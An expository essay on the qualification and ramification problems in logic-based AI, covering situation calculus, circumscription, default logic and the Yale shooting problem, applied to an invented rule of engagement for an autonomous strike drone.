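# The qualification and ramification problems, and rules of engagement for autonomous weapons

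## Actions, their conditions and effects, and the rules given to weapons

The qualification problem and the ramification problem are two difficulties in describing actions precisely enough for a machine to reason about them. The qualification problem is that nobody can list, or check in advance, every condition an action needs to succeed. The ramification problem is that an action has effects beyond those in its description, and these are hard to state and compute. Researchers in artificial intelligence ran into both problems while trying to express everyday knowledge in formal logic. John McCarthy, a founder of the field, illustrated the qualification problem with the everyday example of a rowboat, which can fail to get anyone across a river for reasons no one thought to list.

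Military staffs also write conditions on actions. Their orders set out when, where and against what a force may shoot, and a weapon that picks its own targets needs some version of those orders in its software. A soldier who meets a case the drafters never imagined can hold fire and ask, but a weapon out of radio contact has only what its designers and commanders gave it before launch. Whether the qualification and ramification problems also arise in such weapons, and whether the logicians' remedies would help, depends on details of both subjects, beginning with how logicians describe an action.

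### Describing an action

An action's preconditions are the things that must hold before anyone can carry it out, or before it can have its usual effect. For example, a kettle has to be under the tap with its lid open before anyone can fill it. The effect of filling it is that the kettle is full.

McCarthy introduced a notation for such descriptions in 1963, the situation calculus. It has actions (fill, pour), situations in which someone might perform them, and fluents. A fluent is a fact about the world that actions can change, such as "the lid is open" or "the kettle is full". Because its truth varies, a fluent always carries a situation with it: Full(s) means that the kettle is full in situation s. Two more expressions complete the vocabulary. Poss(a, s) means that action a is possible in situation s, and Do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing a in s. The kettle then needs two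 laws, one for the preconditions and one for the effect:

Poss(fill, s) if and only if UnderTap(s) and LidOpen(s)

If Poss(fill, s), then Full(Do(fill, s))

Longer stretches of activity come from nesting. Do(pour, Do(fill, s)) is the situation after someone has filled the kettle and then poured it out.

McCarthy at first defined a situation as the complete state of the universe at an instant. Since nobody could describe such a state in full, the plan was to state a few facts about it and draw conclusions from those. Raymond Reiter, whose 1991 version is now the main one, defined a situation as a history, the sequence of actions performed so far. Under Reiter's definition, filling a kettle and emptying it again leads to a new situation even if the kitchen looks exactly as it did before. The distinction matters more for the use of force, where only one of two identical vehicles may have just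 fired.

A state constraint is a general law that relates fluents to one another and must hold in every state, whatever action is taken. For example, water in a kettle is always where the kettle is. State constraints give rise to indirect effects. The description of "carry the kettle to the table" need only specify that the kettle ends up on the table, and it follows from the constraint that the water ends up there too.

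The two laws about filling imply that the kettle is full afterwards, but not that the kitchen window, shut beforehand, is still shut, because they don't rule out a window that opens whenever someone fills a kettle. A logician has to add an axiom saying that filling the kettle doesn't affect the window, then another for the stove, another for the light, and so on for nearly every pairing of an action with a fluent. A modest domain of 100 actions and 1,000 fluents has 100,000 such pairings. McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described this difficulty in 1969. It is called the frame problem, the problem of stating what an action leaves unchanged without needing so many axioms.

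Reiter's answer was to write one axiom for each fluent instead of one for each pair. For any action a that is possible in s:

Full(Do(a, s)) if and only if either a = fill, or Full(s) and a ≠ pour

So the kettle is full after an action if and only if the action filled it, or it was already full and the action did not empty it. The window has its own axiom, which contains only opening and shutting. This removes the need for the endless axioms, but it relies on two assumptions about completeness. First, the axiom covers only possible actions, so it requires a full account of Poss, and the qualification problem is that nobody can give one. Second, "if and only if" requires a full list of the ways the kettle can become full or empty. The ramification problem arises because an action may empty the kettle indirectly, through a forgotten state constraint, which makes the axiom false.

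### Rules of engagement and mission rules

Rules of engagement, or ROE, are directives from a military authority on when, where and how its units may use force. In the United States, the defence secretary approves standing rules for all forces, and commanders request additions for particular operations. For a NATO operation, the alliance's governing council approves the rules, and member governments can hold their own troops to stricter ones. In both cases, commanders lower in the chain of command can usually tighten the rules but not loosen them.

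ROE are subordinate to the law of war, the treaties and customary rules that bind all sides in an armed conflict. Under that law, attackers must aim only at military targets, must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain they expect, and must take precautions to spare civilians. ROE cannot authorise what the law forbids, so an attack that breaks no rule of engagement can still be unlawful. ROE often forbid what the law would allow, because they also serve political and tactical purposes. A government may, for instance, keep its pilots away from a lawful target near a neutral border for fear of drawing the neighbour into the conflict.

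The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) treats the law and the ROE as separate obligations. It requires the people who authorise, direct or operate autonomous weapons to comply with the law of war, applicable treaties, weapon safety rules and the ROE. A drone cannot have these duties, so the people responsible must make sure before launch that it will stay within the rules when it works alone.

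Vestner (2024), in *Rules of Engagement as Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence*, observed that existing international law offers no specific guidance on military uses of AI and proposed ROE as a framework that could supply it. Vestner argued that ROE are holistic, specific, and concrete yet flexible, and that they suit the regulation of human-machine teams and of human control over AI systems. The argument is persuasive for teams, but flexibility is harder to preserve in a weapon that has lost contact with its operators, because a written rule is flexible only while someone is there to interpret it.

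Mission rules narrow the ROE further by setting one mission's area, time window, types of target and reasons to abort. The ROE for a whole campaign might allow attacks on enemy missile launchers, while the mission rules for one drone on one night allow them only in a certain valley and only before dawn. The Department of Defense directive relies on such limits. It requires autonomous weapons to complete their engagements within a timeframe, a geographic area and other operational constraints that match the intentions of commander and operator. A weapon that cannot do so must break off or get further input from its operator, and if it has lost its radio link, it must break off.

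### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon still counts if an operator is watching and could override it, as long as it needs no further input to attack.

A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Under the glossary, a specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a particular model of tank. A missile that an operator fires at one chosen launcher is therefore semi-autonomous, however sophisticated its guidance. A drone sent to find and strike launchers in general is autonomous, because its operator has chosen only a type of target and its software selects the individual launchers.

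The core of this wording dates from the first edition of the directive, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quoted when it came out in November 2012. The only difference in the main clause is that the earlier text had "a human operator". Dropping "human" changes little, since the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

It is less certain whether the definition changed in 2026. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the Secretary of War, the administration's name for the defence secretary, 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. According to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. CSIS wanted the definition itself revised to include the software that links the steps from finding a target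 to striking it. Senator Gallego (2026) dated the order to 5 June and wrote to the secretary a week later. He was worried about any revision that speeds up fielding, compresses testing or curtails human judgement over the use of force. In late July, Tan (2026) was still arguing for an update in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, and complained that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

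The 90 days ran out on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the department met the deadline. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a draft dated 3 November, Lundgren and Wood (2026) still quoted the 2023 text as the best example of what they call the standard view. The International Committee of the Red Cross, Human Rights Watch and many scholars share that view. It therefore makes sense to use the 2023 wording.

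This definition is broad. Lundgren and Wood point out that it covers weapons that have existed for decades, including missiles that home on radar signals, systems that shoot down incoming missiles, and even landmines (the directive excludes mines from its scope, but they fit the wording). It doesn't require artificial intelligence. A British military document of 2017 used a much narrower definition, limited to systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed the government to say that it had no autonomous weapons and intended to develop none. Lundgren and Wood object that such a definition serves a political aim and fits hardly anything. In 2026 a United Nations expert group agreed on a definition for lethal autonomous weapons only. It stays close to the American one but adds that the system can engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". States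 that accept some such definition still disagree about what limits to put on the weapons. The broad definition is more useful for the qualification and ramification problems, because what matters for them is that no person looks at the particular case before the weapon fires.

### An invented rule

Real ROE are often classified, and real mission rules are long. The following rule is invented, numbers included, and no armed force has issued it:

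> A drone that has lost its radio link may strike a vehicle inside a set area between 04:00 and 06:00 if no protected object lies within 200 metres and the drone's classifier is at least 90% confident that the vehicle is a missile launcher.

The classifier is software that assigns a type to each object in the drone's camera image and gives a confidence score for each assignment. If those scores are accurate, one in ten of the vehicles that only just reach 90% is not a launcher. A protected object is something the law of war protects from attack, such as a hospital or a school. The area, the hours and the target type are ordinary mission rules. The 200-metre distance is a crude way to turn the law's concern with harm to civilians into something a computer can measure.

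This drone is autonomous under the directive's definition because its operator has specified a type of vehicle rather than a particular one. It is also unsupervised while the link is down. It therefore falls outside the exemptions from senior review, which cover uses such as supervised defence against incoming attacks and non-lethal weapons used against equipment. Three senior officials would have to approve it before formal development and again before fielding, unless the deputy secretary waived the review for urgent military need. Before development, those officials must verify, among other things, that the design and planned use account for risks to non-targets.

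In the notation of the kettle, with v for the vehicle, the rule looks like this:

Permitted(strike(v), s) if LinkLost(s), and InArea(v, s), and the time in s is between 04:00 and 06:00, and Confidence(v is a launcher, s) ≥ 0.9, and no protected object is within 200 metres of v in s

The right-hand side is a short list of things to check, in the same form as the preconditions for filling a kettle. The left-hand side differs because it expresses permission. Poss(strike(v), s) would mean that the drone is able to make the strike, and a drone can be able to make a strike that nobody has permitted. All the conditions concern s, the situation before the strike, rather than Do(strike(v), s), the situation after it.

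The list is short and could easily be extended. The Department of Defense's definition of a weapon's "failure" gives a longer list of possible causes, including human error, malfunctions, coding mistakes, jamming, spoofing, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". A policy document can end its list with a catch-all like that last item, but a programmer has no way to turn it into a test.

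If every condition of the example rule holds at 5:10 one morning, what else might be true in situation s that would make the commander who approved the rule call off the strike? And what might be true in the resulting situation, Do(strike(v), s), besides a wrecked vehicle, that would have kept the commander from approving the rule?

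## The qualification problem: why a list of preconditions stays incomplete

By the law given for the kettle, anyone can fill it when it is under the tap with its lid open. But if the water company has shut off the main, both conditions hold and nobody can fill it. Adding a third condition, that the water is on, fixes the law only until someone finds a tap with a seized handle. McCarthy tried the same exercise with boats and concluded that diligence would not be enough to close such gaps.

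### The rowboat and the dunce

In the late 1950s, McCarthy proposed a program that would store its knowledge as sentences of logic and decide what to do by deduction. Such a program needs to know ordinary things, including how people use boats. McCarthy (1977), in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, tried to write that knowledge as a rule: if a boat is at one point on a shore, some things get in, the boat travels to another point and the things get out, then they are at the second point. He judged this too rigid to be true, because a rowboat may leak or have no oars. Even if the rule requires oars and no leaks, a critic can ask for more conditions. McCarthy's own example was a passing hawk that drops a cowpat squarely onto the exhaust stack of a diesel boat. He named this difficulty the qualification problem, after the qualifications, or reservations, that people attach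 to general statements.

Three years later, in *Circumscription*, McCarthy returned to the rowboat with a well-known puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. McCarthy imagined giving the puzzle to "an inventive dunce", who suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. The puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, but it doesn't rule one out either. When the questioner excludes bridges, the man proposes a helicopter, and then a winged horse. The questioner gives up and explains the solution, but the man objects that the boat might leak or lack oars. Once that is settled, he asks whether a sea monster might swim up the river and swallow the boat.

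Leaks and sea monsters are obstacles to rowing, and such obstacles make a list of preconditions incomplete. Bridges and helicopters also spoil the puzzle, but only by adding other ways to get across. McCarthy dealt with both kinds of complication at once because he thought he could exclude them all by assuming that nothing relevant exists beyond what the story and common knowledge imply. Circumscription was his formal method for making that assumption. He rejected the easier fix of adding a sentence to the puzzle guaranteeing that nothing can go wrong with the boat. He thought this would be cheating, since people solve the puzzle without it.

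The most famous example is in neither paper. A potato in the tailpipe will keep a car from starting, but drivers turn the ignition key without checking for one. Tenenberg and Weber (1992), in *A Statistical Solution to the Qualification Problem*, credited the example to McCarthy's 1977 paper, which doesn't contain it. Thielscher, in *The Qualification Problem*, was more careful and credited it to McCarthy on the word of two other researchers, Matthew Ginsberg and David Smith. The potato is a better example than the sea monster because it is quite possible and would take only a few seconds to check for, yet it would be odd for a driver to do so.

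### Listing, checking and staying true

Writers use "qualification problem" for several claims that are worth distinguishing, because a solution that addresses one may not address another.

The dunce's objections support the claim that nobody can list all the conditions. Tenenberg and Weber distinguish domains that may be too complex for people to formalise completely from domains where someone could write the list but it would be too long to use. Ginsberg and Smith noticed that obstacles also have exceptions. A potato in the tailpipe does not stop a car that has two tailpipes, so the condition "no potato in the tailpipe" is too strict for that car, and the corrected condition will have exceptions too.

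A separate claim is that nobody can check all the conditions on the list. Even if an engineer produced a complete list for starting a car, the driver would still have to confirm that there is fuel in the tank, that the battery has charge, that the fuel pump is intact, and so on. People start cars without any of these guarantees. Thielscher drew a practical conclusion about how to describe the action. If the absence of a potato in the tailpipe is an ordinary precondition, a robot that has to establish every precondition before it acts must inspect the tailpipe before every journey. Each condition that a programmer adds to make the list more accurate is one more thing for the robot to verify, and a robot with the full list might never finish checking and set off.

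A precondition can also stop holding between the check and the action. In Thielscher's example, a driver checks the tailpipe and finds it clear, but it clogs while the driver walks round to the door and gets in. In the situation calculus, the driver checked the pipe in situation s, but walking to the door is also an action, so the driver turns the key in Do(walk, s). Even a complete list of preconditions, checked without error, only describes s. Similarly, the drone in the example rule may correctly establish that no protected object lies within 200 metres and launch its missile, and an ambulance may turn into the road while the missile is in the air.

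More experience helps an armed force list more of the preconditions, better sensors help it check the ones it has listed, and a shorter delay between check and action leaves less time for them to change. Better sensors do not help with conditions that nobody thought to check.

### Whether "no finite list" is a theorem

People often make the strong claim that no finite list of preconditions is ever enough, which sounds like a mathematical result. McCarthy (1979) came close to this claim in his draft notes, *Circumscription and philosophy*, where he wrote that the conditions for an action seemed to require "an infinite amount of detail". In the paper published in 1980, he weakened this to "an impractical and implausible number of qualifications".

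The weaker wording is better because the strong claim, that no list of preconditions can be complete, is false if taken literally. "Nothing prevents the boat from crossing" is a complete list with one item. McCarthy recognized that such a law, read strictly, amounts to the statement that people can use a tool for its purpose unless they can't. He defended it as a prompt to make a plan that uses the tool, but it is useless as a condition to check before setting out.

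So a theorem that every list of preconditions is incomplete would have to be about conditions someone can test. Even then, an infinite number of obstacles wouldn't prove it, because one general condition can replace endless particular ones. A hull can leak in infinitely many places, but "no water is coming in" covers them all, and a rower can test that by looking down. Very general conditions tend to be harder to test, though. "The boat is sound" covers the hull, the oars and the rowlocks, so the rower has to go back to a list to check it. A proof would need to show that every set of testable conditions, however general, misses some obstacle. Whether that is true depends on what is in the river, which logic can't settle.

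McCarthy observed, but did not prove, that however many requirements he wrote down for a rowboat, anyone could still think of another. Programmers rely on a similar observation about bugs, also without a proof. But this kind of observation is evidence only about the kind of setting it came from, and McCarthy's came from open domains, where nobody knows all the relevant objects and events in advance.

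Marvin Minsky, another founder of artificial intelligence, argued that these endless exceptions made logic the wrong tool for common sense. He did so in a presidential address in 1982, according to *A Bird Can Fly*, a draft from that year among McCarthy's files. Birds can fly, for example, except for ostriches, dead birds and whatever other exceptions anyone might think of. His criticism extended to the newer logics, in which new facts can overturn a conclusion. The examples don't support so broad a claim. They are a serious objection to a logic whose conclusions stand whatever else turns out to be true, but a logic that lets us withdraw "this bird flies" when we learn that the bird is dead is at least the right kind.

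### Where a finite list is enough

In a closed domain a finite list is enough, and it can be short. The standard example is the blocks world, in which a robot stacks toy blocks of equal size on a table. In Thielscher's version, robot r can move block u from v onto w under these conditions:

Poss(move(r, u, v, w), s) if and only if u ≠ w, and v ≠ w, and Clear(u, s), and On(u, v, s), and Clear(w, s)

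Clear(u, s) means no other block is on top of u. The list of preconditions is complete because the designer decided what the world contains and left out glue, weight and batteries.

The same holds for a large class of formal descriptions. *On Action Theory Change* (Varzinczak, 2014) uses a finite set of laws, as is usual in the field, and a finite set of fluents, which are facts that are either true or false. With n such fluents there are at most 2ⁿ states, so somebody could in principle list every state in which an action is possible. A finite list must therefore exist, provided that nothing outside those fluents affects whether the action is possible. It may be very long, since thirty fluents already allow more than a billion states.

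With real blocks, a move can fail even when every listed condition holds. Thielscher imagined a robot called Robbie that tries to move one block onto another and fails, although both are clear. The block may have stuck to the table, the gripper may have jammed, or Robbie may have run short of power. Because the axiom contains "if and only if", it contradicts a report that all five conditions held and the move was impossible. A program that accepts both has inconsistent beliefs. Shakey, an early robot that moved physical blocks, avoided this problem because its makers kept it in an artificial environment where nothing unexpected could disturb it.

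In Varzinczak's example, an agent believes that a token, a free hand and a few other things are enough to buy coffee from a machine. If there is a blackout, or the agent's arm rusts and sticks, its theory needs revising. McCarthy (2006), in *The Philosophy of AI and the AI of Philosophy*, used the term "bounded informatic situation" for a setting in which a person has decided beforehand which phenomena count. In such a closed domain, people redesign the system from outside if that choice turns out badly. A chess program whose opponent types in the moves is in this kind of setting. A robot that plays by looking at a board and moving the pieces has to work out from a camera image which piece stands where, and it can get this wrong. Its camera and arm make its situation open, even though the rules of chess are still closed.

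Expertise doesn't guarantee a complete list of preconditions either. McCarthy's example was Lord Kelvin, who calculated the earth's age from how fast it must have cooled from a molten state. Kelvin's first answer was 98 million years, which he later cut to between 20 and 40 million. His arithmetic was right, but the answer was far too low, because radioactive decay keeps the earth hot and nobody knew of radioactivity until 1896. Kelvin had accounted for every heat source known at the time, but his result also depended on there being no others, which he had no way to test.

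### The objection from probability

Many people first object that the sea monster is improbable. On this view, a reasoner doesn't need to list obstacles and rule them out, because it can give each one a small probability and calculate from there.

McCarthy had two replies. The first was that nobody can assign a probability to the puzzle's whole situation, cannibals included, so it is hard to take seriously the probability of a bridge given that situation. The second, which he thought more relevant, was that people settle on the normal reading, with no bridge and no sea monster, before they consider such possibilities at all. Probabilities need a sample space, the set of possible outcomes, and someone who has never thought of sea monsters has no sample space that includes them. McCarthy (1990), in *Artificial Intelligence, Logic and Formalizing Common Sense*, added that scientists choose the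 sample space informally, before the probabilistic theory begins, and that a machine with human-level intelligence would have to make this choice itself. He also complained that advocates of probabilistic rules had never worked out exactly which probabilistic sentences to use.

The remark about how people think is not decisive, since a machine need not think in the same order. The remark about sample spaces is a stronger objection, because it rules out any scheme that assigns a probability to each obstacle separately. Such a scheme assigns no probability to an obstacle that nobody has thought of.

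Tenenberg and Weber got round this by assigning probabilities to the action's success and leaving the obstacles alone. If a car has started on 95% of the occasions when someone turned the key, then everything that can stop it amounts to 5%, including things that nobody has imagined. The sample space has two members, starting and not starting. Their argument rests on an identity, in which the bar means "given" and every term assumes that someone has turned the key:

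P(starts) = P(starts | potato) × P(potato) + P(starts | no potato) × P(no potato)

A driver who has never heard of the potato trick can still measure the left-hand side, and the measurement already includes any failures potatoes have caused. If pranksters began blocking tailpipes, the car would start less often and the measured rate would fall.

The estimate also changes with new facts. In Tenenberg and Weber's illustration, the car starts 95% of the time in general, 70% of the time in cold weather, and 90% of the time in cold weather with extra-strength antifreeze. Exceptions to exceptions need no special treatment. Occasions with a potato in the tailpipe form one class, and those where the car also has a twin exhaust form a narrower one, each with its own rate. This is the best answer to McCarthy because, for an action that people have performed many times in similar conditions, it provides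 the probabilistic sentences he said were missing, without a list of preconditions. It is less useful for an action that nobody has tried before, and a driver whose car has failed to start can't use a 5% failure rate to find the fault.

### A thousand small obstacles

Some invented numbers show how well the method can work. Suppose that an action has 1,000 possible obstacles, none of which anyone has listed. Each has a chance of 1 in 100,000 of being present on a given occasion, independently of the rest, and any one of them is enough to stop the action. The action succeeds only if all 1,000 are absent:

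P(success) = (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.990

The chance of failure is therefore just under 1%. Adding up the chances gives 1,000 × 1/100,000, or exactly 1%, which is almost the same because two obstacles rarely occur together. No single obstacle is worth worrying about, since removing one would lower the failure rate by only a thousandth of its value. Counting the failures, about 100 in 10,000 attempts, would give the rate without anyone having to identify the obstacles.

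The 1% failure rate, which came from adding up the chances, depends heavily on the obstacles being independent. Suppose instead that all 1,000 obstacles are effects of hard frost, which comes on one night in 1,000. Each still has an overall chance of 1 in 100,000, so its chance on a frosty night must be 1 in 100. If the obstacles are independent on such a night, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. The action then practically always fails in a frost and never fails otherwise, so its overall failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. The 1% estimate is therefore ten times too high as an average over all nights, but a hundred times too low for a frosty night.

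Adding up the chances of the obstacles can overstate the average failure rate but never understate it, even when the obstacles share causes. But the sum doesn't show that a shared cause makes machines fail together. Suppose a hundred identical machines go out every night. If their obstacles are independent, about one machine fails each night. If frost causes all the obstacles, none fails for years and then nearly all hundred fail at once. Testing may not reveal this, because a 200-night trial has about a four in five chance of meeting no frost, and the machines would then finish with a perfect record.

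Tenenberg and Weber would tell the planner to use the rate for frosty nights whenever there is a frost, which is sound advice if someone has measured that rate. But their rates are ranges, and in their system the rate for a narrower class of occasions replaces the general one only if its range is no wider. In their example, the car generally starts between 95% and 97% of the time, and the few records of cars with potatoes in their tailpipes support only a range from 10% to 98%. Given that there is a potato in the tailpipe, the system would still put the chance of the car starting at 95% or more. Records of rare or new circumstances are nearly always thin, so the rule tends to keep the general rate where there is least reason to trust it.

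An opponent makes the calculation even less reliable than frost does. Potatoes are rare in tailpipes because hardly anyone wants to put them there. A person who wants to stop a particular car needs only one of the thousand obstacles, and will look for one that is easy to arrange and that the driver doesn't check. The risk then depends on whether the opponent thinks of the potato and can reach the car, and the figure of 1 in 100,000 no longer applies. If the opponent does both, the engine will almost certainly not start. An opponent who finds out which conditions the driver checks can more easily guess which ones the driver doesn't. Once the driver starts to check the tailpipe, the opponent can switch to the battery, so even a failure rate measured under attack soon goes out of date.

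McCarthy's 1977 paper classifies problems by difficulty, starting with whether success depends on other people's cooperation or on overcoming their resistance. If it does, a reasoner may have to discover what those people want and predict what they will do. McCarthy assumed away this difficulty and then others until he had a simpler class of problems, and the qualification problem appeared there. His rowboat example therefore allows for accidental faults, such as a leak, but not for sabotage.

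The one-in-ten error rate at the example rule's 90% threshold is a measured rate of the kind Tenenberg and Weber had in mind. It holds only while the drone meets the same mixture of vehicles as in the classifier's tests, and in war somebody is usually trying to change that mixture. An enemy who parks nine convincing dummies beside every real launcher can raise the error rate from one in ten to nine in ten.

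## Assuming that nothing is wrong: default reasoning about preconditions

A failure rate is useful only to someone who has a record of past attempts. A traveller who borrows an unfamiliar rowboat has no such record but usually sets off anyway, assuming that nothing is wrong with the boat until water comes in. This is a default assumption, a conclusion held unless evidence against it appears. The traveller can make it without listing the obstacles or counting past failures. Ordinary logic, however, has no way to withdraw a conclusion when new evidence contradicts it.

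### Taking a conclusion back

A proof is a sequence of sentences, each of which is a premise, an axiom or a consequence of earlier sentences, so it is still a proof when more premises are added. Suppose a program has proved that a rowboat can cross the river, and then learns that the hull has a hole. The old proof is still valid. If the program also has a law that boats with holes can't cross, it can now prove the opposite as well, and its beliefs are inconsistent.

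Deductive logic is monotonic, meaning that adding premises can add conclusions but never remove them. McCarthy pointed out that neither extra sentences nor an extra ordinary rule of inference would change this. In non-monotonic reasoning, new facts can remove earlier conclusions. McCarthy's circumscription is non-monotonic because its conclusions depend on the whole collection of facts, including what is missing from it.

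To circumscribe a property is to assume that the only things that have it are those that must have it, given the facts. Let A(P) stand for the facts, which mention a property P, and let A(Φ) be the same facts with some other property Φ in place of P. The formula is then:

A(Φ) ∧ ∀x (Φ(x) → P(x)) → ∀x (P(x) → Φ(x))

The symbol ∧ means "and", ∀x means "for every x", and the arrow means "if … then". In words, if a property Φ also satisfies the facts, and everything with Φ has P, then everything with P has Φ. So no set containing only some of the things with P would satisfy the facts.

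Suppose there are two boats, the Swan and the Heron, and the only fact given about faults is that the Swan is faulty. Let P be "is faulty" and Φ be "is the Swan". Replacing P with Φ in the facts gives A(Φ), "the Swan is the Swan", which is true. Everything that is the Swan is also faulty, so the formula implies that everything faulty is the Swan, and the Heron is therefore sound. If someone adds the fact that the Heron is faulty, A(Φ) also includes "the Heron is the Swan", which is false, so the conclusion no longer follows.

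Now suppose the only fact is that the Swan or the Heron is faulty. Circumscription then implies that either the Swan is the only faulty boat or the Heron is. McCarthy got a similarly indecisive answer in an example with blocks. A model is a way for things to be that fits the facts, and it is minimal if the set of things with the circumscribed property can't be made smaller without contradicting those facts. Here there are two minimal models, one for each boat. Circumscription supports only what is true in all the minimal models, so it doesn't settle which boat to take.

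McCarthy did not regard conclusions reached by default as certain. A reader of the missionaries puzzle can take it as settled that there is no bridge, because puzzles by convention leave out nothing relevant. Someone who met the six travellers on a real riverbank would treat this as a hypothesis and might look upstream for a bridge.

### A clause for everything that might go wrong

In the blocks world, five conditions were supposed to guarantee that a robot could move a block, and a single unexplained failure contradicted the law. Thielscher rewrote the law with two more clauses:

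Poss(move(r, u, v, w), s) if and only if u ≠ w, and v ≠ w, and Clear(u, s), and On(u, v, s), and Clear(w, s), and not Ab(Movable(u), s), and not Ab(Gripper(r), s)

Ab stands for an abnormality, an unlikely circumstance that would block an action and is assumed absent by default. Ab(Movable(u), s) means that block u can't be moved in situation s for some abnormal reason, and Ab(Gripper(r), s) means that robot r's gripper isn't working normally in that situation. Neither specifies the reason, so the first covers glue, a nail or spilt jam.

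These clauses resemble the empty law that people can use a boat unless they can't, but they are more useful because the robot doesn't have to check them. Instead, it circumscribes Ab, which means it assumes as few abnormalities as the facts allow.

Suppose that in the initial situation, S0, block A is on the table and both A and B are clear. None of these facts requires an abnormality, so circumscription leaves none, and the robot Robbie can move A onto B. Now add a law about glue:

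If GluedToTable(x, s), then Ab(Movable(x), s)

The conclusion still follows, since nothing suggests that there is glue under A. But if Robbie learns that GluedToTable(A, S0) is true, A must be abnormal and the conclusion no longer follows. There is no contradiction, because Robbie had only assumed that A was movable. The new law is also consistent with Robbie's unexplained failure, which now implies that something was wrong with the block or the gripper.

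### The glue that fails for no reason

The method breaks down once one action can block another. Thielscher credited this discovery to Lifschitz's *Formal Theories of Action (Preliminary Report)* (1987) and illustrated it by giving Robbie some glue. Gluing a block to the table has its own preconditions and effect:

Poss(glue(r, x), s) if and only if Has(r, Glue, s), and Clear(x, s), and On(x, Table, s), and not Ab(Movable(x), s), and not Ab(Gripper(r), s), and not Ab(Usable(Glue), s)

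If Poss(glue(r, x), s), then GluedToTable(x, Do(glue(r, x), s))

Let S1 be the situation after Robbie tries to glue A to the table in S0. Common sense supports three predictions: Robbie could move A onto B in S0, could instead glue A to the table, and could not move A in S1, after gluing it.

Circumscription supports none of them. Every model contains at least one abnormality, because if nothing is abnormal in S0, the gluing works and A sticks to the table, which makes A immovable and therefore abnormal in S1. In the commonsense model, that is the only abnormality.

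But suppose that A was already immovable in S0, for no reason. Then Robbie can't glue it, because gluing requires a block with nothing abnormal about it. No glue gets onto A, so nothing makes A abnormal in S1, and Robbie can move it then. This model also has exactly one abnormality. A faulty gripper or unusable glue in S0 would serve equally well, which makes four minimal models:

| The only abnormality | Move A in S0 | Glue A in S0 | Move A in S1 |
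|---|---|---|---|
| A is immovable in S1 (expected) | possible | possible | impossible |
| A is immovable in S0 | impossible | impossible | possible |
| The gripper is faulty in S0 | impossible | impossible | possible |
| The glue is unusable in S0 | possible | impossible | possible |

Logicians call the last three anomalous models. A conclusion has to hold in all four models, and each column contains both answers, so Robbie can't conclude that any of these actions is possible or impossible. A robot that had to show that an action was possible before taking it would therefore take none of them.

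Thielscher's earlier paper *Causality and the Qualification Problem* (1996) illustrates the same flaw with a potato. Someone tries to put a potato in a car's tailpipe and then turns the ignition key. The car should not start, but in an anomalous model the potato is too heavy to lift, so the tailpipe stays clear and the car starts.

### The Yale shooting problem

A year before Lifschitz's paper, Hanks and McDermott at Yale found the same kind of flaw in a proposed solution to the frame problem. The solution treated every change as abnormal and then circumscribed abnormality, so that facts would stay the same unless something changed them. In *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (1986), they tested it on a short story in which a person is alive, someone loads a gun, some time passes, and someone shoots the person with the gun.

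The person should die, which is one abnormal change. But in another minimal model, the gun becomes unloaded during the wait, which is also one abnormal change, and the person survives. Circumscription therefore implies nothing about the outcome except that the person is either alive or dead. Hanks and McDermott got the same two outcomes from two other non-monotonic systems, so the problem wasn't unique to circumscription. Later versions of the example usually replace the person with a turkey.

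Hanks and McDermott noticed that working forwards in time, assuming at each step that nothing abnormal happens, produces the sensible model, while working backwards from the shot produces the other. This suggested preferring models in which abnormalities come as late as possible, a remedy their colleague Yoav Shoham was developing. The gun then stays loaded, because its unloading would be an earlier abnormality than the death. The same preference would have made Robbie's gluing succeed.

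The remedy, which is to assume that abnormalities occur as late as possible, fails when an action has a random outcome. In one of Thielscher's examples, a driver parks in a neighbourhood where a prankster sometimes puts potatoes in tailpipes, so after the wait there may or may not be a potato in the driver's. A reasoner using the remedy will favour the outcome with no potato and expect the car to start, although the driver has good reason to doubt it.

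Hanks and McDermott also had a more general objection to the hope that one simple extension of logic would yield sensible defaults in any subject. If somebody first has to work out the right preference for each kind of problem, they argued, that preference is the real theory, and writing it as a circumscription axiom adds little. The objection is fair, and any repair has to rest on a principle that makes sense apart from the example it fixes.

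### Assuming away only what nothing caused

Thielscher's 2001 repair uses such a principle. In the expected model, A is immovable because Robbie glued it down, whereas the abnormalities in the other three models have no cause. Thielscher therefore made the default assumptions rule out only abnormalities without a known cause. By default, nothing is abnormal at the start, and nothing becomes abnormal later unless an action makes it so.

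This requires treating an abnormality as a fluent. Under one causal law, gluing a block makes it immovable, and under another, freeing the block makes it movable again. Immovability is then an indirect effect of gluing, so the repair depends on a method for working out indirect effects. Like other fluents, an abnormality lasts until something changes it. If Robbie glues A down and then moves other blocks, A will still be stuck.

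Things can also go wrong through no action of the robot's, as when someone else glues a block down overnight. Thielscher allowed for outside causes at every step and added a default that none has occurred. These defaults are rules of default logic, which Reiter published in 1980. Each rule has the form "if you believe α, and β is consistent with what you believe, conclude γ". Applying as many rules as can consistently be applied together produces a set of conclusions called an extension. If the rules conflict, there are several extensions, and a cautious reasoner accepts only the conclusions they all share.

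Simple circumscription could not remove every abnormality in the glue example, and it gave no basis for choosing which one to keep. Under Thielscher's rules, the defaults no longer conflict, because Robbie's assumptions that nothing is wrong in S0 and that no outside cause intervenes can both be true. The gluing succeeds, and A becomes immovable in S1. This change has a cause, so it doesn't violate any default. Thielscher proved that there is exactly one extension, which contains all three of the common-sense predictions.

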